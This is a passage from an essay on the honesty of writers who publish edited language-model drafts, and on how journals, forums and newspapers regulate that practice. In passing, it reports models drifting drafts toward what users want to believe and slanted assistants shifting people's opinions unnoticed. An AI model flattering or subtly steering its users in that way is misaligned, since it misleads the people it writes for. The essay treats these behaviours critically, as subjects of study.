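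Now suppose they all use a model that puts the flat sentence in 80% of its drafts, whatever the columnist thinks. The convinced columnists leave it alone, and the unsure ones sometimes notice it and add a hedge.

| How the columnists work | Convinced columnists who publish the flat sentence | Unsure columnists who publish it | Chance that its writer is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 90% | 20% | 82% |
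| Model draft, no editing | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Model draft, unsure columnists catch 40% | 80% | 48% | 63% |
| Model draft, unsure columnists catch 90% | 80% | 8% | 91% |

Readers see the same words in every row, but what they can learn about the writer from them ranges from nothing, when nobody edits, to a great deal, when people edit well. In this example, edited drafts are a better guide to what the columnists think than their unaided writing when the catch rate is above about 78%. TsviBT accepts something similar, writing that the objection gets weaker the more a person changes the model's text.

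The claim that no thinking lies behind a model's text drew many objections. Some commenters pointed out that models correct themselves and look things up while working on a task. TsviBT answered that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar or geography but lack the deeper ones that produce new concepts. Even if models have minds, their text is not the editor's testimony. LessWrong's moderators take this view in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, their announcement of the new rules. For them, it is enough that someone other than the named writer produced the text.

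How much a text's origin matters also depends on its content. One commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim that a simple arithmetical procedure eventually turns every positive whole number into 1. The second collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both posts, the number would be as valuable as before, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would lose all their value, even if no reader could have told that a model wrote them.

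Most articles fall somewhere in between. The commenter was thinking of a post that a LessWrong user called Buck had written with Claude's help. Readers had to take two of its remarks on trust, one about Buck's teenage years online and one about what Buck's acquaintances believed. Buck then published the draft from before the model's involvement, which contained both remarks word for word. Readers couldn't have told from the finished post alone whether the remarks were Buck's own, which is a good reason for writers to keep their earlier drafts.

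The software developer Simon Willison applies a similar distinction to individual sentences. Willison (2026) himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He lets models write documentation for his software, but removes statements such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason. This rule is harder to follow when an opinion reads like a report. For example, "the study shows that the policy worked" contains a judgement about how good the study was.

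### Clear prose as evidence of clear thought

Justis Mills, the editor who rewrote Claude's abstract from scratch, argues that clear prose used to be evidence of clear thinking, because people who don't understand an idea write about it confusingly until they have sorted it out. Readers can no longer assume that the writer of a clear article has done this work, because a model will turn a vague idea into clear prose without anyone sorting it out.

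Łukasz Stafiniak, who writes a philosophy blog with Claude, replied to Mills in March 2026 with *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak and Claude, 2026). Stafiniak and Claude argue that prose was never a reliable guide to the quality of ideas, since some elegant philosophy papers have muddled arguments and some nearly unreadable ones contain original ideas. They also suggest that expertise can make writing harder, because an expert has to put a web of connected ideas in sequence. They recommend judging ideas on their merits, because a reader who rejects anything that sounds like a model will miss some good work.

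That advice works best for texts like the Collatz post, where the reader can inspect the argument. It doesn't help much with the veterans' stories or with a columnist's report of how sure they are. Following it also takes time, so people look for shortcuts.

Stafiniak and Claude also think that Mills has missed a worse problem. They say a good model not only polishes a vague idea but surrounds it with supporting arguments, examples and citations that fit together well but have drifted towards what the user would like to be true. They give no measurements, but the experiments with slanted writing assistants make this plausible, since people's opinions moved towards the assistant's slant and few noticed. If they are right, the writer's agreement is a poor test of a draft, because the model may have given them a slightly more flattering version of their own view.

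### The case for endorsement

People can vouch for sentences they didn't write. A president who delivers a speechwriter's speech still makes the promises in it and can't disown them by blaming the speechwriter. Couples who repeat traditional wedding vows mean them, although they chose none of the words. A careful editor, who may change half the sentences in a draft, has more control over it than a couple has over their vows.

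Critics can answer that everyone knows presidents have speechwriters, so listeners don't treat every phrase as a clue to the president's thinking. A speechwriter can also ask what the president believes before writing a line and explain afterwards where a claim came from. A commenter on TsviBT's essay thought nearly the same objection would apply to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, but that this had never been a problem because ghostwriters cost far more than a model. The comparison therefore helps both sides, since models make an old question of honesty much more common rather than raising an entirely new one.

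Unaided writers also misstate their views. In the discussion of LessWrong's new policy, one commenter said the aim was to let readers trust that a writer won't reread a post and find it isn't what they meant. Somebody objected that "pure human writing does not meet this bar," and the reply was that writing with a model is much worse. Neither side offered figures, and nobody seems to have measured how often people disown sentences they wrote themselves. Without that comparison, a few embarrassing model-written sentences don't show that edited drafts are less honest than other writing.

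Writers working in a second language have a further argument. One scientist who replied to Mills pointed out that most people who write scientific papers aren't native English speakers. Before language models, many had to ask a colleague to correct their English as a favour, and broken English made them sound less intelligent than they were. If clear prose is evidence of clear thought, these writers' unaided prose misleads readers about how clearly they think, and a model can correct that.

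Someone writing in a second language may also find it harder to notice when "suggests" has become "shows". A physicist with poor English may know exactly how strong a result is, so a contributor to *policy for llm writing on lesswrong*, a discussion of the forum's earlier rules, is too sweeping in claiming that people who write badly usually judge writing badly too. But the physicist still has to recognise whether an English sentence conveys the result's strength accurately. They could check the claims in a translation of the finished text into their first language, although the translation might introduce its own errors.

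Some texts would not exist without a language model. TsviBT argues that someone who has investigated a subject thoroughly could write something better than the model's version, and that someone who hasn't shouldn't publish the model's surprising claims. Stafiniak has a full-time job, and he and Claude say that without the model his ideas would have stayed in notebooks and conversation logs. They see thinking and writing sentences as separate activities that people used to have to combine.

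They also openly acknowledge that the result is "not a faithful transcript" of Stafiniak's considered views. He keeps some of the model's arguments, examples and citations that he wouldn't have written himself because he finds the resulting picture interesting. Their essay is therefore a better defence of publishing clearly labelled conjectures than of editors who claim to stand behind every sentence. Stafiniak attributes every article on the blog to Claude, so readers know that they aren't getting his own words.

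Readers don't know which claims Stafiniak would defend. The essay's postscript acknowledges this and suggests distinguishing the theses he would defend under pressure from those he is trying out. It begins with the claim that a friend had raised the question "after reading a draft". Stafiniak added a note in brackets that Claude had jumped to conclusions, because the friend hadn't seen the article. By leaving the error visible, he showed readers one place where he had checked the model's text, but they can't tell how many other sentences he checked and found to be right.

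### Neel Nanda's offer

The new policy requires authors to set apart text that a model has written or substantially revised. The announcement illustrates the reason with an awkward conversation. A reader asks why the writer is so confident of a claim, and the writer has to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident.

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that this would cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a full draft, gives Google's Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He first proposed a label showing how much a model had contributed. Someone replied that the label wouldn't help, because a half-generated post could mix the writer's real experiences with ones the model had made up.

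Nanda then offered to declare that he stood by a post as much as if he had written every word, and said he would cut any model-written text he considered false testimony. One commenter didn't trust people to make this judgement, especially as models become more persuasive. Another, evidently on the site's staff, had "been surprised by how bad people are" at judging whether such a declaration is true. According to a further reply, established users misjudged this too, although less often than new ones.

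The same staff member also said Nanda's declaration was roughly the standard they applied, and was willing to let writers skip the label if those writers first asked the moderators for a second opinion. So the two sides largely agreed on what makes a text a writer's own, but disagreed about whether writers can tell when they have met that standard.

Nobody in the exchange gave a count of these misjudgements. Moderators read many posts, but they can't tell from a post alone whether its writer believes it. They are also more likely to notice model-written posts that people edited badly. Still, participants in the Maryland experiment rated edited drafts as fully in their own style when measurements suggested otherwise. This finding concerns style, not belief, but it makes the staff member's doubt reasonable.

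Nanda's own posts were a poor test of the disagreement, because moderators were happy with all four he linked to. They regarded cleaning up dictation as different from asking a model to write, and he had spoken most of the content before giving it to the model.

Another user in the discussion worked in much the same way with Claude and, two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, reported no unwanted insertions or omissions. In a later update, the user found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and was rewriting everything by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out explanations that other readers would need, and didn't report any claims that Claude had distorted. This doesn't prove that people can't judge their own edited drafts, because the user had misjudged how useful the text was rather than vouched for something false.

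### A 60% belief and the word "shows"

Suppose a columnist has read a study of free school breakfasts and is 60% confident that they raise attendance. The model's draft contains the sentence "The study shows that free breakfasts raise attendance", and she approves it.

"Shows" implies that the finding is true, so it would be odd to write "The study shows that breakfasts raise attendance, but they don't." "Suggests" would leave room for doubt.

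By Williamson's rule, the columnist shouldn't make the claim, because she doesn't know that breakfasts raise attendance. A rule that requires only justified belief probably forbids it too, since she thinks there is a 40% chance that it's wrong. Lackey's teacher can appeal to evidence better than her own opinion. The columnist could do the same only if the study really were conclusive and she were being too cautious. On Moran's view, she has given readers her word and owes them a correction.

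These verdicts are the same whether she or the model wrote "shows". The defenders of endorsement are right that the sentence is now her assertion, and it's a bad one. TsviBT's complaint is also right, because a reader will overestimate her confidence, and she will have no good answer if asked why she is so sure.

She might also have written "shows" herself, as many people do out of habit, in which case the model hasn't made her column any less honest. If she would have written "suggests", using the draft has left her readers worse off, with a stronger claim than she would have made. No one can tell which is true from a single sentence, or from her sincere statement that she approved it.

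### Lying, negligence and honest mistakes

On the traditional definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false, usually in order to deceive. If the columnist notices that "shows" is too strong and keeps it because it sounds better, she is lying about the study, though not about the breakfasts, since she thinks they probably do raise attendance.

If the writer skims the paragraph and misses the word "shows", she has been negligent, meaning she hasn't taken the care readers could reasonably expect. If she reads it closely, compares it with the study and takes "shows" to mean "provides some evidence", she has made an honest mistake.

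It's also possible that reading the draft raised her confidence from 60% to 90%. In that case, she means what the sentence says, and if a good argument changed her mind, she has done nothing wrong.

People who sign a text without reading it have no belief about most of its sentences, so those sentences aren't lies. But a signature usually implies that the signer has read the text, which they know they haven't done. Signing can therefore be worse than careless, particularly when the signer tells a court or an employer that they have checked the text.

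Evidence about catch rates affects what counts as negligence. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*. *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose one draft in five contains a serious error, and an editor believes she catches 90% of such errors by reading. She would then put the chance that an edited draft still contains one at 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If she catches only a third, as the physicians in the patient-message simulation did on average, the chance is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 13%. The expected harm is almost seven times what she thought. Checking the draft against its sources for 15 minutes may then be the minimum she should do, even if it seemed excessive before.

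An editor who has never heard of this research can honestly believe that careful reading is enough. Once she knows about it, "I read it carefully" is a weaker defence. Trying harder doesn't help much, since warnings failed to protect people in several experiments. She would do better to use a method that doesn't rely on her noticing errors, such as comparing versions or opening the sources. She could also tell readers which parts she hasn't checked, so that she isn't vouching for them. TsviBT also allows a writer to label a claim as a guess in advance, but not to decide after being proved wrong that it was never serious.

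The duty is hardest to define for overstatement. No experiment has reliably measured how often editors catch missing hedges, so the columnist can't work out how likely she is to overlook "shows". If people who write alone often overstate their evidence, it would also be unfair to excuse them and call an editor negligent for the same sentence. Under a consistent standard, everyone would take care in proportion to the risk, which might be higher or lower for an editor than for someone writing alone.

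### What perfect editing would leave unsettled

An ideal editor's finished texts would contain only claims the editor believes, stated as firmly as the editor believes them, with nothing important missing. Such an editor would change "shows" to "suggests" when they were less sure than the draft, and would never have to disown a sentence. Researchers could test how close real editors come to this by having some people write an article alone and others edit a language model's draft, then asking everyone how sure they were of each claim and why. A separate group would read the articles and guess those answers. If the guesses were equally accurate for both kinds of article, critics would have to give up the claim that edited drafts mislead readers about what writers believe.

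Some of their other objections would still apply. TsviBT wants to see how a person's ideas fit together, including the gaps and rough edges. Even a clumsy, literally incorrect sentence can help readers work out what the writer meant, and a model's polished version removes those clues. TsviBT also reports that writing always produces new thoughts, which someone who only approves sentences may never have.

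One of the forum's moderators was more worried about model-written text than the others. Responding to the policy announcement, this moderator said that false statements beginning with "I" matter less than the implied promise that everything in a post is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. Even a perfect editor could approve thirty true sentences that they would never have bothered to write. The effort of writing discourages people from including dull points, and a model removes most of that effort.

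Perfect editing also can't make writers independent sources if their arguments share an origin. TsviBT imagines that David turns against Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. David thinks he has two independent witnesses, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. In the same way, ten columnists might receive the same argument from the same model, find it convincing and publish it sincerely. Readers would think that ten people had reached the conclusion separately.

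How much this matters depends on why people are reading. Someone looking up a clinic's opening hours wants the right hours and doesn't care who phrased them, but someone reading a letter of condolence probably does care, even if the sender agrees with every word. Political columns, scientific papers and forum posts are harder cases because readers want accurate claims and also want to know what the writer thinks.

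### Credit for the good parts and blame for the bad

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use generated text can deserve full blame if it is harmful or wrong, because they chose to use it and should have checked it. They also argued that these people deserve less credit for good text than if they had written it themselves, because credit usually depends on skill and effort.

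One reply is that this isn't unfair, because praise is for whoever did the work, while anyone who failed in a duty can deserve blame. A landlord who hires a builder, for example, gets little praise for fine brickwork but a lot of blame for renting out a house without having it inspected.

Another reply is that editing is skilled work too. Someone who finds three false claims in a draft and restores a missing exception deserves credit for its accuracy, even if they deserve none for its style, which came from the model. Readers can't easily give that credit, though, because a well-corrected draft looks like one that needed no correction.

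Users may also earn more credit if the model has learned from their earlier work. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues later tested this in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had received extra training on the users' own writing. For harmful texts, this training mostly made no significant difference to how much users were blamed. These public judgements may not match what users deserve, but they still affect writers.

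The asymmetry gives writers a reason to keep quiet about using a model, because disclosure can reduce their credit for a good text without relieving them of blame for a bad one. Stafiniak and Claude expect some readers to close the tab when they see "By Claude" at the top of an article, but they keep the byline because they consider secret use of a model dishonest.

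## What publishers and forums require of writers who use models

Journals, preprint servers, forums and newspapers rarely see how a writer corrected a model draft, because they receive only the finished text and perhaps a sentence about the tools used. Some of their rules make writers responsible for the result, on the assumption that they will then check it carefully. Other rules restrict the use of model-generated text, on the assumption that many writers won't.

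### Medical journals and the duty to review

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Its *Use of AI by Authors* forbids listing a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. People are responsible for whatever a chatbot contributes, and they should "carefully review and edit" its output, which can be incorrect, incomplete or biased.

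The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, had taken much the same position three years earlier. COPE (2023) added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, and that authors are fully responsible even for the parts it produced. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, updated its policy in August 2026 with a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the network's reminder that authors are responsible for all content, whether AI or people produced it.

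ICMJE warns that output may be incorrect, incomplete or biased, which covers factual errors, omissions and at least some shifts of emphasis. Its main remedy is careful review, but the physicians in the patient-message simulation missed about two-thirds of the errors when they reviewed drafts. ICMJE makes authors responsible for proper attribution and full citations but doesn't tell them to compare versions or trace each claim to its source.

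In the committee's defence, it can decide who is responsible without knowing how many errors authors catch. Authors who expect to take the blame may also find better ways to catch errors. The expectation of blame works best for errors that somebody can prove, such as an invented reference, because few people complain about overstatements.

Authors must also disclose their use of AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls for them to name the tool and its purpose. A statement such as "We used ChatGPT to edit the discussion" would be true whether the author compared every change with the original or only skimmed the result.

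ICMJE treats failure to disclose AI use as possible misconduct in some circumstances. Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* reports that COPE now lists undisclosed AI use as a kind of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper. A journal could therefore retract an accurate paper because its authors hid a model's help, but would probably issue at most a correction for a paper whose authors disclosed the help and overlooked an exception the model had dropped.

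### What preprint servers tell authors to check

SocArXiv, a server for social science preprints (papers posted before peer review), adopted its *AI Policy* (2026) in March after machine-generated submissions overwhelmed its moderators. Authors may use models for translation, copyediting and some preparatory work if they disclose it. They must have "thoroughly reviewed and confirmed" any generated content they submit, which includes checking that cited sources exist and that the paper describes them accurately.

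This instruction is much more specific than ICMJE's. An author who follows it has to open the sources, and should then notice if the model has exaggerated somebody else's findings. It protects less against exaggeration of the author's own results, because there may be no cited source to check them against.

SocArXiv also bans generated text that authors use verbatim, including whole paragraphs and sections. An author who publishes a generated paragraph unchanged breaks this rule even after checking it against every source and finding no errors. Changing a few words might avoid the ban without making the paragraph more accurate.

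Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, wrote that the moderators insist on human judgement and won't enter a "technological arms race". They are volunteers with a queue of papers and can hardly check every citation, so they look for warning signs such as fake data or grand theories with little support. If an author has used a model for translation, the moderators may ask for the original text, which lets them check for changes of meaning.

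The preprint server arXiv, which hosts much of the research in physics and computer science, punishes authors who leave obvious signs that they didn't read their own paper. TechSpot reported that in May 2026 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban for leaving in phrases such as a chatbot's question about whether the user would like any changes. After the ban, authors must publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can submit to arXiv again. Such a phrase is good evidence of carelessness, but a paper without one may not have been read carefully either, since the phrase takes only a second to delete.

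SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server, says in *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* that authors must disclose substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of a substantial portion of the text. This requirement does not cover deleting "may" from one sentence.

Rules like this also require authors to know which kind of help they had. The European Association of Science Editors warned in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) that journal editors may struggle to tell whether an author edited a model's draft or a model edited the author's. LessWrong's current rule depends on that distinction.

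### LessWrong's change of rule

LessWrong's first rule, from March 2025, allowed people to use a model's help if they worked on the result. The guideline in *policy for llm writing on lesswrong* was at least one minute of work per 50 words, and writers couldn't include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. They had to vouch for the whole post and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The rule resembled *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal on Gwern.net that writers should check that a model's references support the text and that its edits are improvements.

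The minimum for a 1,000-word post was 20 minutes. Participants in the InkSync experiment took an average of 44 seconds to check a claim. At that rate, a writer could check about 27 claims in 20 minutes, with no time left for rewriting. That may be enough for a personal essay, but it's tight for a post with many factual claims. Moderators also couldn't tell how a writer had spent the time.

In practice, the ban on the AI style mattered most. The moderators admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that it had amounted to a ban on using models, and that they had enforced it "very inconsistently" on established users. The new rule of March 2026 requires writers to put model text in a block that names the model, even if they edit the text afterwards.

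| How the writer worked | Marked block? |
|---|---|
| Edited a model's draft | Yes |
| Had a model rewrite several sentences in a row of their own draft | Yes |
| Had a model make light changes to a few scattered sentences | No |
| Read a model's suggestions and typed their own changes | No |
| Used facts or arguments that a model had found, in their own words | No |

The moderators explained that a model's editing "often involves rephrasings, added qualifiers, and swapped vocabulary" that change the meaning. The essay study supports this, since models changed some students' conclusions even when correcting grammar. The moderators argued that writers overlook these changes because people don't pay close attention to text in the typical model style. This is plausible, but their only evidence was a link to another discussion. They also justified the rule by arguing that a model's text isn't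 the testimony of the person who posts it.

The exemption for light edits fits awkwardly with the concern that models change a writer's meaning, because even a small edit can do that. Claude-haiku turned "perhaps America is not ready" into a firm conclusion by deleting one word. Still, a few scattered changes to a writer's own text are easier to check than a whole model draft.

One reader objected that the rule marks the wrong thing, because they cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than the words. Somebody replied that using bad information from a model is like using a bad search result. The answer was that many people overestimate how reliable models are, and so make more confident mistakes. The objection is sound for factual errors, which rewording doesn't remove, but weaker for overstatement, which is an error of wording.

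Another user worried about a clause that counts "borrowed" language as model text. Taken literally, it would mean that anyone who might write about a subject should avoid discussing it with a model, in case the model suggested the best term for something. The moderators replied that they meant whole phrases. Others pointed out that good writing with a model rarely divides into human and model blocks. The moderators partly agreed, but thought finer distinctions would make the system harder to understand.

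The moderators gave no exact limit for how much model editing is "substantial", writing that they would "know it when we see it". Software also rejects posts with too much apparent model text outside the blocks designated for it. They extended this automatic rejection to established users and announced a stricter threshold.

### What an automatic label measures

In May 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked writers to disclose their use of models. In July it switched to automatic labels. It reported that some writers had claimed to have substantially edited low-effort text. Some of them may have been lying, but others may have believed what they said, like the participants in the Maryland experiment who thought their edited drafts were fully in their own style.

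An automatic label doesn't require trust in the writer, but it doesn't show whether the writer checked the text, because a detector such as Pangram estimates only whether a model produced the wording. Suppose an editor corrects all ten errors in a 1,000-word model draft by changing two words for each. The model still wrote 98% of the words, so even a perfect detector would label the text. If a second editor instead rephrases every sentence of the draft without correcting anything, the detector might find no model wording, although all ten errors remain.

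Latin America Risk Report's *On using AI to write newsletters* describes heavy use of AI for research and drafting, yet detectors rate the newsletter 100% human. The writer sometimes gets two full drafts from a model, discards them and starts again from a blank page, keeping some of the model's facts and ideas. The rating may well be correct about the wording, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts.

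People can also read too much into a high score. Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI, and Dossier's *The Wall Street Slop Journal* treated this as evidence that no human had touched it. Druckenmiller said that he had rejected some of the model's suggestions. The score can't show whether he did, because rejected suggestions don't appear in the finished text.

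Detectors can still help moderators who have too many posts to read. Suppose, for illustration, that writers have properly checked 80% of posts in human wording but only 40% of posts in model wording, and that a detector labels every post in model wording and no others. Moderators would have good reason to read the labelled posts first, since 60% of them would not have been properly checked, compared with 20% of the rest. But rejecting every labelled post would also remove the 40% that writers had properly checked. The label would become less useful if careless writers learned to rephrase their drafts to avoid it.

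### The professor and the investor

In August 2026 the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reached opposite decisions about AI-assisted opinion columns, less than two weeks apart.

Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense his column on American tariffs. After publication, the Financial Times explained in an added note that its code of conduct "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process", Tobitt reports. The code allows exceptions only under certain conditions and with approval.

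Druckenmiller's column criticised the US Treasury's attempts to lower long-term bond yields. He confirmed he had used AI but denied it had written the whole thing, and told the news site NOTUS, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, said that what mattered was whether a column reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it. He said nobody could doubt that this one was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal added no disclosure after Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI, and that its newsroom follows different standards from its opinion pages.

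Hausmann's column got the disclaimer although Pangram found less model-written text in it than in Druckenmiller's. Tobitt gives the score as 79%, and the Greek site Newsbomb gives it as 71%. The Financial Times asked Hausmann how he had produced the text. An author who used a model to condense a draft and then restored every condition the model had dropped would still break the newspaper's rule.

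Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, questions whether it makes sense to stop people from using AI to condense their own work, when Microsoft Word has long flagged their sentence structures. Condensing is riskier than accepting a grammar suggestion because the author has to notice what the model left out. A human editor can also cut something important, but can check with the author first and explain the cut if asked.

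Gigot had good reason to think that Druckenmiller held the view in his column. Choi Won-jin, writing for the Korean outlet Newspim, quotes him as saying that he had talked about the subject for more than 15 years. According to the same report, the column said governments *always* lose when they try to support asset prices against economic fundamentals. An editor who has known a contributor for years can know which side he is on, but not whether he believes "always" or would have written "usually".

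Most other newspapers seem closer to the Financial Times. PJ Media's *AI Can Write the Manual. Should It Write the Column?* (2026) reports that the journalism publication Nieman Lab contacted editors at 24 prominent newspapers. None of those who responded embraced the Journal's approach, and several newspapers ban AI-generated opinion pieces. Matthew Fleischer of the San Francisco Chronicle said, "Our audience is paying for the words and thoughts of human beings." Gigot's test is meant to protect only the thoughts, but it can't fully protect them if a single word can change how strong a thought is.

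Some outlets have removed articles rather than just adding a note. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, and that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it.

### Why writers may keep quiet

In a follow-up column, Gigot argued that Druckenmiller's use of AI needed no disclosure. He said it wouldn't be honest to claim that the Journal's contributors never use such tools, and that Druckenmiller's sin in his critics' eyes was "admitting its use". That is a good argument against promising readers pages free of AI, but it doesn't explain why a newspaper shouldn't add a note once a writer has confirmed using AI.

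Some people who sign a text can't accurately disclose whether AI was used to write it. PJ Media reports that the news site New York Focus checked 54 opinion pieces by New York politicians with the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 28. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in ten pieces in total. Four denied using it, nine didn't reply, and five said they couldn't be sure. Politicians often sign what their staff have written, so those five may have been honest. But a rule that relies on the named author to disclose AI use fails if the author doesn't know about it.

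Writers who do know may fear how readers will react. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* (2026) reports research in which AI labels reduced trust in true posts about science and increased it in false ones. This result may not apply to a signed column with a note about how the author used a model, but it suggests that readers don't simply become more careful when they see a label.

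LessWrong's moderators faced a related problem when they designed the marked blocks, because a more conspicuous label would help readers but give writers more reason to avoid it. Neel Nanda expected to interpret a block as a "high probability of slop", and another user joked that the blocks would show whom to ignore. The moderators had made the blocks unobtrusive, with little more than a different font and a short heading, to avoid discouraging writers from using them. Several readers then missed where the model's text ended, and one nearly complained that the announcement had broken its own rule before noticing that its model-written passage was in a block.

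Suppose a writer loses the trust of 10 readers in every 100 by disclosing a model's help, and of 50 by getting caught concealing it. A writer who cares only about keeping readers' trust will conceal the help if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Journals that threaten retraction increase the penalty for getting caught, and detectors increase the chance of it. But detectors are least likely to catch people who rephrase a draft thoroughly, whether or not they have corrected its claims.

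If those writers stay silent, the labels will mostly go to people who disclose honestly and people who paste in a model's text unchanged. Readers who keep finding mistakes in the pasted text may stop trusting any labeled text. Editors who disclosed honestly would then lose readers because of the label, even if they had checked every claim.
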